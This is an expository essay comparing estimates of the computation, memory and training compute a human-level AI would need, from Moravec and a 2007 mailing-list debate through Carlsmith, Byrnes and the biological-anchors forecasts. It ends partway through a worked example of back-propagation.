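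He multiplied by the 4 bits when he should have added them, which made his own case look weaker than it was. He also wrote 10,000 neurons for a column that has 100,000, although his total fits the larger number. At 21 bits a connection, each neuron needs 210,000 bits, or 26,250 bytes, and the whole column needs about 2.6 GB.

Mahoney answered that the full matrix takes only twice as much space, which is about right on the corrected figures, and that it runs faster. A list of connections makes the processor jump around in memory and wait for each item, whereas a graphics processor (GPU) can work through the rows of a matrix in parallel. But nine out of ten cells hold a zero, so the matrix needs ten times as many multiplications. It is faster only if its layout speeds up the arithmetic more than tenfold, and Mahoney gave no timings.

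| One column of 100,000 neurons | Entries | Bits per entry | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of connections | 10^9 | 21 | 2.6 GB |
| Full matrix | 10^10 | 4 | 5 GB |
| List, at the memory per synapse of IBM's simulation | 10^9 | about 160 | 20 GB |

The last row shows how far a real simulation was from Gorelik's ideal. Dharmendra Modha (2007) reported that IBM researchers had fitted 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each into the one-terabyte memory of a supercomputer. That is about 20 bytes per synapse, seven or eight times Gorelik's 21 bits. The machine's 4,096 processors took ten seconds to simulate one second of activity.

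Mahoney's matrix is practical for a column but not for a whole brain. In a 2009 post about the Jaguar supercomputer, he calculated that a full matrix for 10^11 neurons would take 10^10 terabytes, against 4,000 terabytes for a list of connections. The choice of data structure therefore changes the memory needed by a factor of 2.5 million, which is more than Moravec's entire shortfall. This modestly supports Gorelik's side, since nobody would seriously try to build the larger version.

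Gorelik's second argument for needing less hardware was that an AGI could do without most of the work a mouse's brain does. He thought the "lion's share" of that brain was used for recognizing images and sounds, controlling muscles at high speed and coping with a more stressful environment than an AGI would face.

How much this saves depends partly on how AGI is defined. Porter's definition required a machine to make sense of what it sees, so the machine could not skip vision. A looser definition could leave vision out, since a blind person is no less intelligent than anyone else. Even then, the saving may be small compared with the range of hardware estimates. Dropping 90% of a brain's work reduces the hardware needed by one order of magnitude, while Mahoney's estimates of the memory an AGI would need had differed by six.

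Mahoney had also observed that in several decades nobody had found a way to use the reliability of digital hardware to reduce the computation that neural networks need. Gorelik replied that researchers' failure to find the right algorithms did not mean that the hardware was insufficient. His logic was correct, but the lack of AGI in 2007 was consistent with either explanation. An algorithm that ran well on old machines would have supported Gorelik's view, while Mahoney's would have gained support if an old algorithm had begun to work on new machines.

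They also disagreed about how many algorithms an AGI would need. Mahoney accepted that other methods beat neural networks at arithmetic, deduction and chess, but said neural networks were among the few algorithms useful for language, speech, vision and robotics. He found this unsurprising because they imitate something that neurons already do. Gorelik objected that people use different algorithms for vision, speech and controlling the body.

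Neuroscientists have had the same argument. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that the brain is a messy collection of specialized mechanisms with the view that it mostly runs a single learning algorithm. Support for the second view goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a simple, uniform architecture. An engineer trying to match the brain may need many separate ideas if the first view is right, but a single discovery could be enough if the second is. The remaining question would then be how much compute the algorithm needs.

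### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, takes the single-algorithm view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) but still considers missing ideas a bigger bottleneck than computing power. He believes that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence", that language models lack it, and that their developers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

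Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and repeats the same kind of unit about 100 million times. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with that same unmodified design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which helped anyone survive on the savannah. Byrnes infers that an AGI would not need separate research for each new job. A person operating an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, and he expects the right algorithm to do the same.

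McCarthy's objection to Moravec does not apply to Byrnes's argument, which requires only that the brain's design works, not that it is the best or only possible one.

Byrnes also uses something close to McCarthy's slow-run test. Researchers have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers of the cortex do. A correct and complete theory, he argues, would give them a simulation that could see, talk, reason and run a company. The existing simulations are toys, so he concludes that nobody has the theory yet. Moravec's supporters could again reply that a learning system may need a great deal of compute before it does anything impressive. Byrnes can resist this reply only because he thinks the brain's algorithm would take little compute to train.

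One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem that was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize, to argue that people can miss a hard idea for a long time and that it may still turn out to be elegant.

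Byrnes also predicts that language models will help researchers find the new algorithm only as ordinary software tools do. If the models can generate new ideas, the compute used for today's systems could lead to the insight he thinks is missing.

Byrnes's argument about compute starts from the fact that algorithms differ in how much performance they get from a given amount of it. When researchers fitted scaling laws in 2020, transformers and an older design called the LSTM followed different curves. A very different algorithm would have its own curve, so the ones measured today may not apply to it. That alone is no reason to expect a better curve. Byrnes bases his low estimate of the compute needed, perhaps a single gaming GPU even for training, on his views about what the brain computes.

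One commenter on the post accepted that a better algorithm might exist but doubted that the first working version would need little compute. The commenter thought the core of language models was simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to current systems took years of research. In the commenter's view, an early version of a brain-like algorithm might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and its developers would run it on the largest clusters they could get long before anyone made it work on one chip. The commenter also estimated that AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best humans.

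Byrnes replies to arguments of this kind that something specific would have to hold the new algorithm back once it was doing impressive things, and he can't see what that would be. He expects getting from there to superintelligence to take at most 30 person-years of research, helped by about 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain. In a note added in July 2026, he referred to his later post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which argues that the long series of efficiency gains in language models, to the extent it is real, comes from their dependence on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share.

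The commenter's objection seems stronger on this point. The brain shows that an efficient algorithm exists, but researchers usually get a method working before they make it efficient. Even if the main thing missing is an idea, more compute may allow a cruder version of it to work.

Byrnes and McCarthy agree that ideas matter most, and both suspect that the answer will look simple in hindsight. McCarthy wanted to look for it by studying the problems that any intelligent system faces in the world and formalizing common sense facts about the world, while Byrnes thinks it is in the cortex. Moravec put hardware first, but he did not expect AI to resemble a brain either. A successful machine that is nothing like a brain would therefore support McCarthy's claim that machines need not copy brains, but it would not show that ideas had been the bottleneck, because it might have succeeded through sheer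 computing power. A successful brain-like machine that trained on one GPU would show that Byrnes was right that an idea had been missing and that the brain was the place to look for it.

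## How much computation and memory a human-level mind needs

Moravec's figure of a million-fold shortfall and Byrnes's figure of a single gaming GPU both depend on an estimate of how much computation a brain does. Nobody can measure this directly, so researchers take a part of the brain they understand fairly well, work out how much computation a computer would need to do the same job, and scale up to the whole brain. Their results differ by many orders of magnitude, mainly because they disagree about which details of the brain matter.

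### Scaling up from the eye

The first of Moravec's two 1976 estimates began with vision. He assumed that human vision processes ten images of a million points each second and performs a thousand simple operations on every image, or 10,000 operations a second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so it would take 1.6 million PDP-10s to match human vision. He cut this to 100,000 because a computer could skip some of the operations. Engineers who rewired the machines' components for this one job would need far fewer.

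He reached his second estimate, 40 trillion bits a second for the whole nervous system, by treating each of 40 billion neurons as an on-off switch that can change once a millisecond. For the PDP-10, he counted the instructions and memory locations it could choose among in each microsecond, then reduced the total because many different sequences of instructions have the same result. This gave at most about 10 million bits a second, so the figure for the nervous system was some four million times higher, though he gave the ratio as "about a million".

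In 1998 Moravec made a new estimate based on the retina, drawing on two more decades of work in robot vision. He assumed the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he multiplied by that ratio and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for the whole brain. A PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so by this estimate the computers of 1976 were too slow by a factor of about 100 million.

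The total depends heavily on the multiplier. Moravec estimated that the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count instead of volume gives a multiplier of only 1,000 and a total of 10^12.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue's specialized chips performed the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and the machine roughly matched Garry Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction, and a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible if his estimate had been ten times higher. Later chess programs also make the comparison look weak. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes guesses that a network can play superhuman chess with fewer than 50 million weights,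 while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses.

### Counting spikes

Joseph Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, assuming that somebody had the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive.

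An estimate of the brain's computation can show that a computer is big enough for a human-level mind, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to building a bridge. If the only bridge across a river contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. McCarthy's point about evolution also applies, since the brain is just one design that works.

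Carlsmith put most weight on an estimate based on counting the signals between neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical spike to each of its synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he judged that a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses every second. A simple model uses about one FLOP to calculate each spike's effect on the receiving neuron. Carlsmith allowed up to 100, in case synapses do something more complicated, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

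The same range leaves between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron to determine whether it fires. He expected many computational neuroscientists to think the upper end covers more detail than necessary. He guessed that learning would also fit within this range, partly because some of the processes involved are slow, but he was much less sure of that.

These firing rates undermine Moravec's second estimate, which assumed that a neuron was as likely to change as not in any given millisecond. By Moravec's own measure of information, a neuron that fires about once a second produces 11 bits a second, not 1,000. That would cut the PDP-10's shortfall to a factor of about 50,000. But Moravec counted only what neurons send out and ignored the work of combining thousands of incoming signals.

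Carlsmith's range could also be far too low. Researchers have trained deep neural networks to imitate a single neuron in detail, and a whole brain made of such networks might take 10^21 FLOP/s. Or the range could be too high, because neurons are noisy and redundant, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

Carlsmith's second method resembles Moravec's, but starts from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, takes about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second. In his middle case, Carlsmith assumed that a network as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and that people use 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, for this task. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. This falls within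 the range from his first method, but he described both assumptions as "very made-up", so the agreement is weak evidence.

He also reconsidered the retina. Besides detecting edges and motion, it anticipates where things are moving, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict its output use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But nobody has shown that the job requires networks that large.

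The third method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, or around 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. This limit holds only if the brain's operations erase bits as a computer's do, which they might not.

The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as a message, compared the total with supercomputers' performance on a similar task, and arrived at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a looser comparison with a V100, a GPU that costs about $10,000, and his reasoning suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100.

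| Method | Starting point | Operations per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Retina, 1998 | edge and motion detection, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Retina, other ways of scaling | the same, scaled by 10^3 to 10^6 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, neural networks | networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Spikes | 1 to 100 FLOP per spike at each synapse | 10^13 to 10^17 |
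| Visual cortex | a picture-sorting network | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication | messages across synapses | 10^14 or less, up to 3 × 10^17 |
| Physical limit | 20 watts spent on erasing bits | at most about 10^21 |

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough for a human-level mind, and put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored low estimates, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

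### One gaming GPU

Byrnes thinks there is a 75% chance that a January 2023 gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that researchers already know how to build such an AGI and have spent about three years making it efficient, so his estimate covers only the hardware it would need.

He starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes but argues for 10^14 synapses and one FLOP per arriving spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He would then cut that by perhaps another factor of 100, because he thinks engineers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a computer chip without imitating neurons. He admits he does not justify the factor of 100. He therefore considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very cautious upper limit, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s an RTX 4090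 can do.

Old video games show how much computation a simulation can save by skipping details. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. One programmer's nearly perfect imitation of it had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which had 1,000 times the clock speed. Yet in the 1990s the same games ran well on 25-megahertz PCs, using imitations that skipped details the games rarely needed. But those programmers could find out how the console worked and test their shortcuts on real games. Nobody yet understands the brain well enough to know which details to skip.

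Byrnes's biggest doubt about his own estimate is that researchers may miss some principle the brain uses to save computation, make up for it with brute force, and still not find it years later. In that case, human-level AGI could exist but need thousands of times more hardware than he estimates.

One commenter raised the more technical objection that a GPU reaches its top speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, while the brain's wiring is sparse. The commenter calculated that a dense matrix would need 10^15 weights, mostly zeros, which at 100 updates a second would take 10^17 operations a second. A list of connections avoids the zeros, but memory traffic then limits the speed, which is the trade-off Gorelik and Mahoney argued about. The commenter estimated that traffic at 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can move 10^12, so the job would take 100 cards.

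Byrnes had argued in the post that a brain holds far less information than its number of synapses suggests, and that most of this information is unused at any moment. He gave the example of a friend who has to jog your memory about an old drawing. If your brain searched everything you know several times a second, you would not need the hint. The commenter answered that the amount of information has little to do with circuit size, because circuits that run efficiently do not store information compactly.

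Another commenter multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 1,000 updates a second, which comes to 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second. Seventeen H100s, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU at the time, could do that at their peak speed. But storing the weights at one byte per connection would take 68 terabytes, which is the memory of 850 H100s, or 50 times as many as the computation needs.

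### How much a person remembers

Estimates of memory differ even more than estimates of speed. Moravec assumed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. Ralph Merkle's *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* objects to this kind of reasoning because published counts of synapses range from 10^13 to 10^15, the brain is highly redundant, and a synapse does not necessarily store anything.

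The psychologist Thomas Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, instead estimated memory capacity from measurements of how fast people take information into long-term memory and lose it. He also analysed how much information they would need for tasks that rely on memory. His estimates were around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, roughly a millionth of Moravec's figure.

Mahoney relied on this number in the 2007 mailing-list argument and supported it with a calculation about language. He estimated that people hear and read about a billion characters by adulthood. The mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated that English carries about one bit per character, because readers can largely predict each letter from the ones before it. That much language therefore carries about 10^9 bits. People forget most of the exact words, so this is a generous estimate of what they retain from language,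 but it leaves out everything they learn in other ways.

Mahoney also cited an experiment by the psychologist Lionel Standing, who showed people 10,000 pictures, one every 5.6 seconds. They later recognized roughly 79%. Mahoney calculated that a brain could do this by storing 16 bits per picture, or 2.8 bits a second. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would store about 1.2 billion bits in 20 years. But 16 bits are enough only to recognize a picture, not to describe or draw it. Mahoney conceded that such tests underestimate memory, since people remember vivid pictures better than ordinary ones and no recall test measures the memory needed to catch a ball.

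More recent work on human behaviour gives a similar figure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that the senses take in about 10^9 bits a second while behaviour expresses only about 10. At 10 bits a second, twenty years of waking life comes to 4 × 10^9 bits. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think involves most of the neurons in the nervous system. Their objection matters much more for an AGI that has to control a body than for one that only has to think and write.

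If 10^9 bits is roughly right, the brain has about a million synapses for every bit. Contributors to the 2007 list offered several explanations. One was redundancy, because spare synapses protect against damage and the brain has to learn the same thing many times. Byrnes gives the example of the primary visual cortex, where hundreds of thousands of small patches separately learn to detect edges, while an artificial network can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Another explanation was that most synapses hold skills that nobody can put into words. Mahoney doubted this because a bear or a deer crosses rough ground as well as a person does, with a smaller brain.

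Vladimir Nesov argued that a brain needs far more synapses to learn than to store what it has learned. A brain can learn that two things go together only if some neuron already receives signals from both at the same moment. Nobody knows in advance which pairs will matter, so the brain needs a huge number of synapses already in place.

In a worked example, Nesov estimated how many separate concepts the brain has room for. He assumed 10^11 neurons that each send signals to 10^4 others, with delays that spread the arrivals over about 50 separate moments. If M neurons represent a concept, its signals reach about 200M neurons at any one moment (M × 10^4 / 50). Two such groups, drawn at random from 10^11 neurons, will probably share a neuron once each contains about 300,000, the square root of 10^11. M therefore has to be about 1,500, which Nesov rounded to 1,000, so the brain has room for 10^8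 concepts. If 1% of each neuron's synapses are active, those concepts take up 10^10 synapses, give or take an order of magnitude. The brain would still need all 10^15 synapses to learn them.

Mahoney answered that in most neural models only the average firing rate matters, not the exact timing. Without the 50 separate moments, M drops to about 30, and the same arithmetic gives 3 × 10^11 synapses in use. Learning would then explain a gap of about 3,000-fold instead of a million-fold.

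Porter still found 10^9 bits absurd. He estimated that the cortex has 3 × 10^12 active synapses and allowed 10 bytes for each one's strength and place in the network, which comes to 30 terabytes. The brain uses more energy than any other organ, so he reasoned that evolution would not have kept all that capacity unless it was useful. He accepted that the brain might waste capacity by a factor of 10 or 100, but not by a factor of a million.

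The energy argument shows that the synapses do something, but they could be doing something other than storage. Nesov's account gives them another use, as does Landauer's own suggestion that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their hardware has far more capacity than they need for storage.

Byrnes came to a similar view in 2024, when he corrected his post for confusing the information a brain usefully stores with its capacity to store information. A learner may need to track a vast number of possible beliefs, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one. He thinks this would explain why developers get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. If he is right, an AGI needs much more memory while it learns than afterwards. But Byrnes also believes a real AGI has to keep learning on the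 job, so it could not discard all the extra capacity. He expects the extra capacity to matter less than 1% of the time.

The correction also raised Byrnes's estimate of how much an adult knows, from at most 10 gigabytes to at most 100. He had based the old figure on a comparison with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes, that it held 100 times as much of a certain kind of knowledge as a person does, and that this kind took up a tenth of the human cortex. He raised the limit after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word, but he kept his odds for the gaming PC the same. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a mind near the new limit would not fit on the card without further compression.

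### Brains and real machines

An H100 does about 4 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak, judging by the commenter's figure of 17 H100s for a brain. That is more than the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and 25 H100s would reach the top of his main range. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could already do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. On the most plausible estimates, a large laboratory has for years had enough speed to run a human-level mind.

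Carlsmith stressed that speed is not the only requirement. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the connections, so his program had to recompute them at every step.

Training is a harder test. A person of about 30 has lived for 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s has done 10^24 FLOP by then. Carlsmith's main range gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. A footnote to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure comes from a chatbot's summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, but it is good enough for an order-of-magnitude comparison.

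| If a brain does | FLOP in 10^9 seconds of life | GPT-5's training, in human lives so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 | 5,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 | 50 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 | half |

GPT-5 could not do the full range of intellectual work that people do. On the central estimate of the brain's computation, GPT-5's developers had used 50 times as much compute as a person uses to grow up, so the brain must get more out of each operation. That supports the view that AGI still needs better algorithms. On the highest estimate, GPT-5 had only half as much compute as a person, so a shortage of compute could still explain its limitations. Evolution also prepares a newborn's brain before any learning begins, but Moravec noted that the human genome has only a few billion bits, so it cannot contain much detailed knowledge.

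A commenter on Byrnes's post drew a different conclusion from a similar comparison. Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain has far more connections than GPT-3's 175 billion weights. That difference in size may be why the brain can learn from less data, without any special algorithm. If so, developers could get the same advantage by using more hardware.

Byrnes also points out that raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. For AI systems, the writer Holden Karnofsky has put the same ratio of training to use at several hundred million. Anyone who bases a forecast on the brain's speed has to decide which ratio applies, and the two differ by about seven orders of magnitude.

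### Forecasts from brain estimates

Moravec based his first date, 1986, on a forecast of computing prices. In 1976 a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in large quantities, so a million dollars bought 1,000 of them. He expected the price of computing to fall 100-fold in five years and another 10-fold in the next five, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million machines. By 1998 he had raised the target 100-fold. Even the original target was still several times too expensive, since by his own account a supercomputer with a few million MIPS cost tens of millions of dollars.

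His 1998 forecast was more accurate about speed. He predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, and the RTX 4090 came very close to that by 2023 (an instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the difference is small on this scale). But he expected computers to still have about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which would give a machine this fast 100 terabytes, about 4,000 times what the card has. Nobody had a program that could run a human-level mind on a gaming PC, even at that speed.

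Moravec allowed for training but did not estimate how long it would take. He imagined that manufacturers would train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own processors, then copy the results into each robot.

Ajeya Cotra tried to fill that gap. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022), Open Philanthropy asked her in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She used several "anchors", which were guesses at the compute needed to train such a system. One was the compute a human brain uses while growing up. Another was all the computation in all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, most of it in nematode worms. The central anchors assumed a neural network about as powerful as a brain, trained much as developers trained networks in 2020. In simplified form, the formula for these was:

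training compute = FLOP/s to run the model × seconds of experience per training example × number of examples

Suppose the model runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 examples. If one second of experience is enough to show whether it did well, training takes 10^29 FLOP. If each example lasts a week, training takes 6 × 10^34 FLOP, and if it lasts a year, 3 × 10^36. These estimates use the same brain speed and differ only in their assumption about how the system learns. A person's lifetime comes to 10^24 FLOP at that speed, so even the lowest estimate implies that the machine learns 100,000 times less efficiently than a brain.

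Cotra combined the anchors into a weighted average, projected how fast available compute would grow, and added a rate of algorithmic progress. Her median date was in the early 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 measurement by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed about 30% a year because she expected slower progress on a harder and less well-defined goal. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

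In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that figures from the brain do not constrain a machine with a different design. He expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant, much as people could build aeroplanes in 1920 but not in 1900. He has also guessed that people could eventually design an AGI that runs on a home computer from 1995. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* describes his complaint that guesses about intelligence have no connection to reality if you do not know how it works, and that averaging them will not help. Rough estimates work when each input is off by about a factor of two, because errors in different directions partly cancel, but they fail when one input is wildly wrong.

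The essay's main example is the nematodes. Alexander had defended the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out. He wrote that the predicted date barely changes if you remove them and keep only a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours to days. The essay rejects this defence because the amount of computation in worms has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build a mind, and a method that produces such a number deserves less trust in its other results.

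Alexander thinks the forecast predicted a date about 20 years too late because of its growth rates. He draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared such forecasts with Epoch AI's data on what happened after 2020.

| | Cotra's assumption | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in training compute | 1.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Both together | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold |
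| Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude | 32 | 12 |

Twelve orders of magnitude is Alexander's rough figure for the distance the model had to cover. Starting from 2020, the last row gives 2052 on Cotra's rates and 2032 on Epoch's. (Alexander's text says that Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth overall, but the rates he lists for her multiply to about 2.4.)

On these figures, Cotra's estimate of compute growth contributed nearly as much to the error in her forecast as her estimate of algorithmic progress, which Alexander blames most. Correcting only the rate for algorithms moves the date from 2052 to 2036, and correcting only the rate for compute moves it to 2038. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, but she didn't account for developers also running each training job for longer.

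Alexander judges that the new method Yudkowsky anticipated had not appeared by early 2026. Progress had mostly followed existing trends, apart from a jump around 2024, when developers began to let models work longer before answering. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* counts that jump as the kind of surprise Yudkowsky had in mind. One commenter disagreed, arguing that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people. Alexander still credits Yudkowsky with the better forecast, because Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 through either existing methods or new ones.

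None of this tests the brain estimates. Crox's corrected version of a related model gives a date of 2030, and Alexander counts this in the model's favour because it matches what forecasters now expect, but those forecasters could also be wrong. The date also depends less on the brain estimate than it once did. A tenfold error in that estimate moves the date by almost three years at Cotra's rates but by less than one year at Epoch's.

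## Which features of brains today's systems share

Porter blamed small computers for researchers' use of sparse, simplified designs that were nothing like a brain. The language models that have since surpassed those designs have far more connections, but they still learn and signal in ways that no known brain does.

One rough way to count a model's connections per concept is to divide its parameters by the number of entries in its vocabulary. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and nearly all of them are weights. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a released model with 31,749,975,232 parameters. The table through which the model reads its input uses 438,337,536 of these, at 2,688 per vocabulary entry, so the vocabulary has 163,072 entries and the model has about 195,000 parameters for each. A larger model, described in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*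 (2026), has 250 billion parameters and 196,608 entries, or about 1.27 million parameters per entry.

These numbers overstate how richly connected a single word is. The entries are tokens, many of which are fragments of words, and they share nearly all the parameters. In the smaller model, about 94% of the parameters are in the layers of artificial neurons that process every token. Each entry has just 5,376 weights to itself, half for reading the token and half for producing it.

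Counting weights per neuron gives a closer comparison with the brain. Each neuron in those layers has 2,688 incoming weights and 2,688 outgoing ones. The total is also 5,376, because tokens and neurons both connect to the same list of 2,688 numbers. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) puts the human brain at about 500 trillion synapses, or 6,000 per neuron.

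| System | What is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc in 2017 | rules per term | about 16 |
| 31.7-billion-parameter model | weights per neuron | 5,376 |
| Human brain | synapses per neuron | about 6,000 |
| 31.7-billion-parameter model | parameters per vocabulary entry | about 195,000 |
| Solar Open 2 | parameters per vocabulary entry | about 1.27 million |
| Human brain | synapses per word, for an adult who knows 31,600 words | about 16 billion |

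A fairly small 2026 model already has about as many connections per neuron as a brain, but it has only about 5.5 million neurons, while the brain has some 15,000 times as many. The last row applies the vocabulary calculation to the brain and gives a figure about 80,000 times that of the smaller model, although most of a brain's synapses serve functions other than language.

Porter was therefore right that successful systems would have far more connections than symbolic ones. But the table does not show that they needed a brain-like number of connections, since a weight holds much less information than one of Cyc's rules and a model may have more weights than its task requires.

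### Signals, wiring and memory

A language model gets its abilities from experience, as a brain does and Cyc does not. Any input produces a pattern of activity across many of the model's neurons. Researchers call this pattern a representation, as Northeastern University computer scientist David Bau explains in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*.

Artificial neurons are much simpler than the brain's. An artificial neuron's output originally represented how often a living neuron fires, but the exact timing of the living neuron's spikes can also carry information. Its branches, called dendrites, also combine incoming signals in complicated ways before they reach the cell body. Yet Olin-Ammentorp acknowledges that firing rates alone have been an extremely effective basis for artificial networks, so spikes do not seem necessary for skill with language.

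Brains and transformers are also wired differently. Most of the brain's connections are local, while a neuron in a transformer adds its output to a shared list of numbers that every later layer can read. The brain also keeps learning, and during deep sleep it replays recent experiences and works them into older knowledge without overwriting it. Developers can retrain a finished language model with about 0.1% to 1% of the computation used to train it originally, but the model then loses some of its general knowledge.

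Engineers have arrived at some brain-like features without trying to copy the brain. To save memory and energy, they now store weights with as few as 4 bits, close to the estimated precision of a synapse. Olin-Ammentorp also compares attention, which lets inputs influence one another, with what dendrites do. These similarities suggest that brains and computers share some constraints.

Olin-Ammentorp argues that AI will need more ideas from biology once it has to work in the physical world. A person picks out what matters from everything the senses take in, such as a strange rumble from one wheel of a car. A language model depends on somebody to notice the rumble and type a question. Critics compare this borrowing from biology to gluing feathers to an aeroplane's wings. Olin-Ammentorp answers that aeroplanes never replaced carrier pigeons for delivering small parcels, and that only drones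 eventually did. The example shows that aeroplanes left a job undone, but drones don't have feathers either, so it doesn't show that engineers had to copy birds to do that job.

### Why back-propagation looks unlike a brain

Back-propagation is the least brain-like part of these systems and arguably the most important, since every leading language model depends on it. A chain of three neurons shows the difficulty. With a weight of 0.5 on the first connection and 2 on the second, an input of 1 becomes 0.5 at the middle neuron and 1 at the output. If the right answer is 3, the output is too low by 2.

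Back-propagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error. For the first weight, it multiplies the error (2) by the second weight (2) and by the input (1), which gives 4. For the second, it multiplies the error by the middle neuron's value (0.5), which gives 1. Adding a tenth of each result to its weight raises the weights to 0.9 and 2.1 and improves the output to 1.89.

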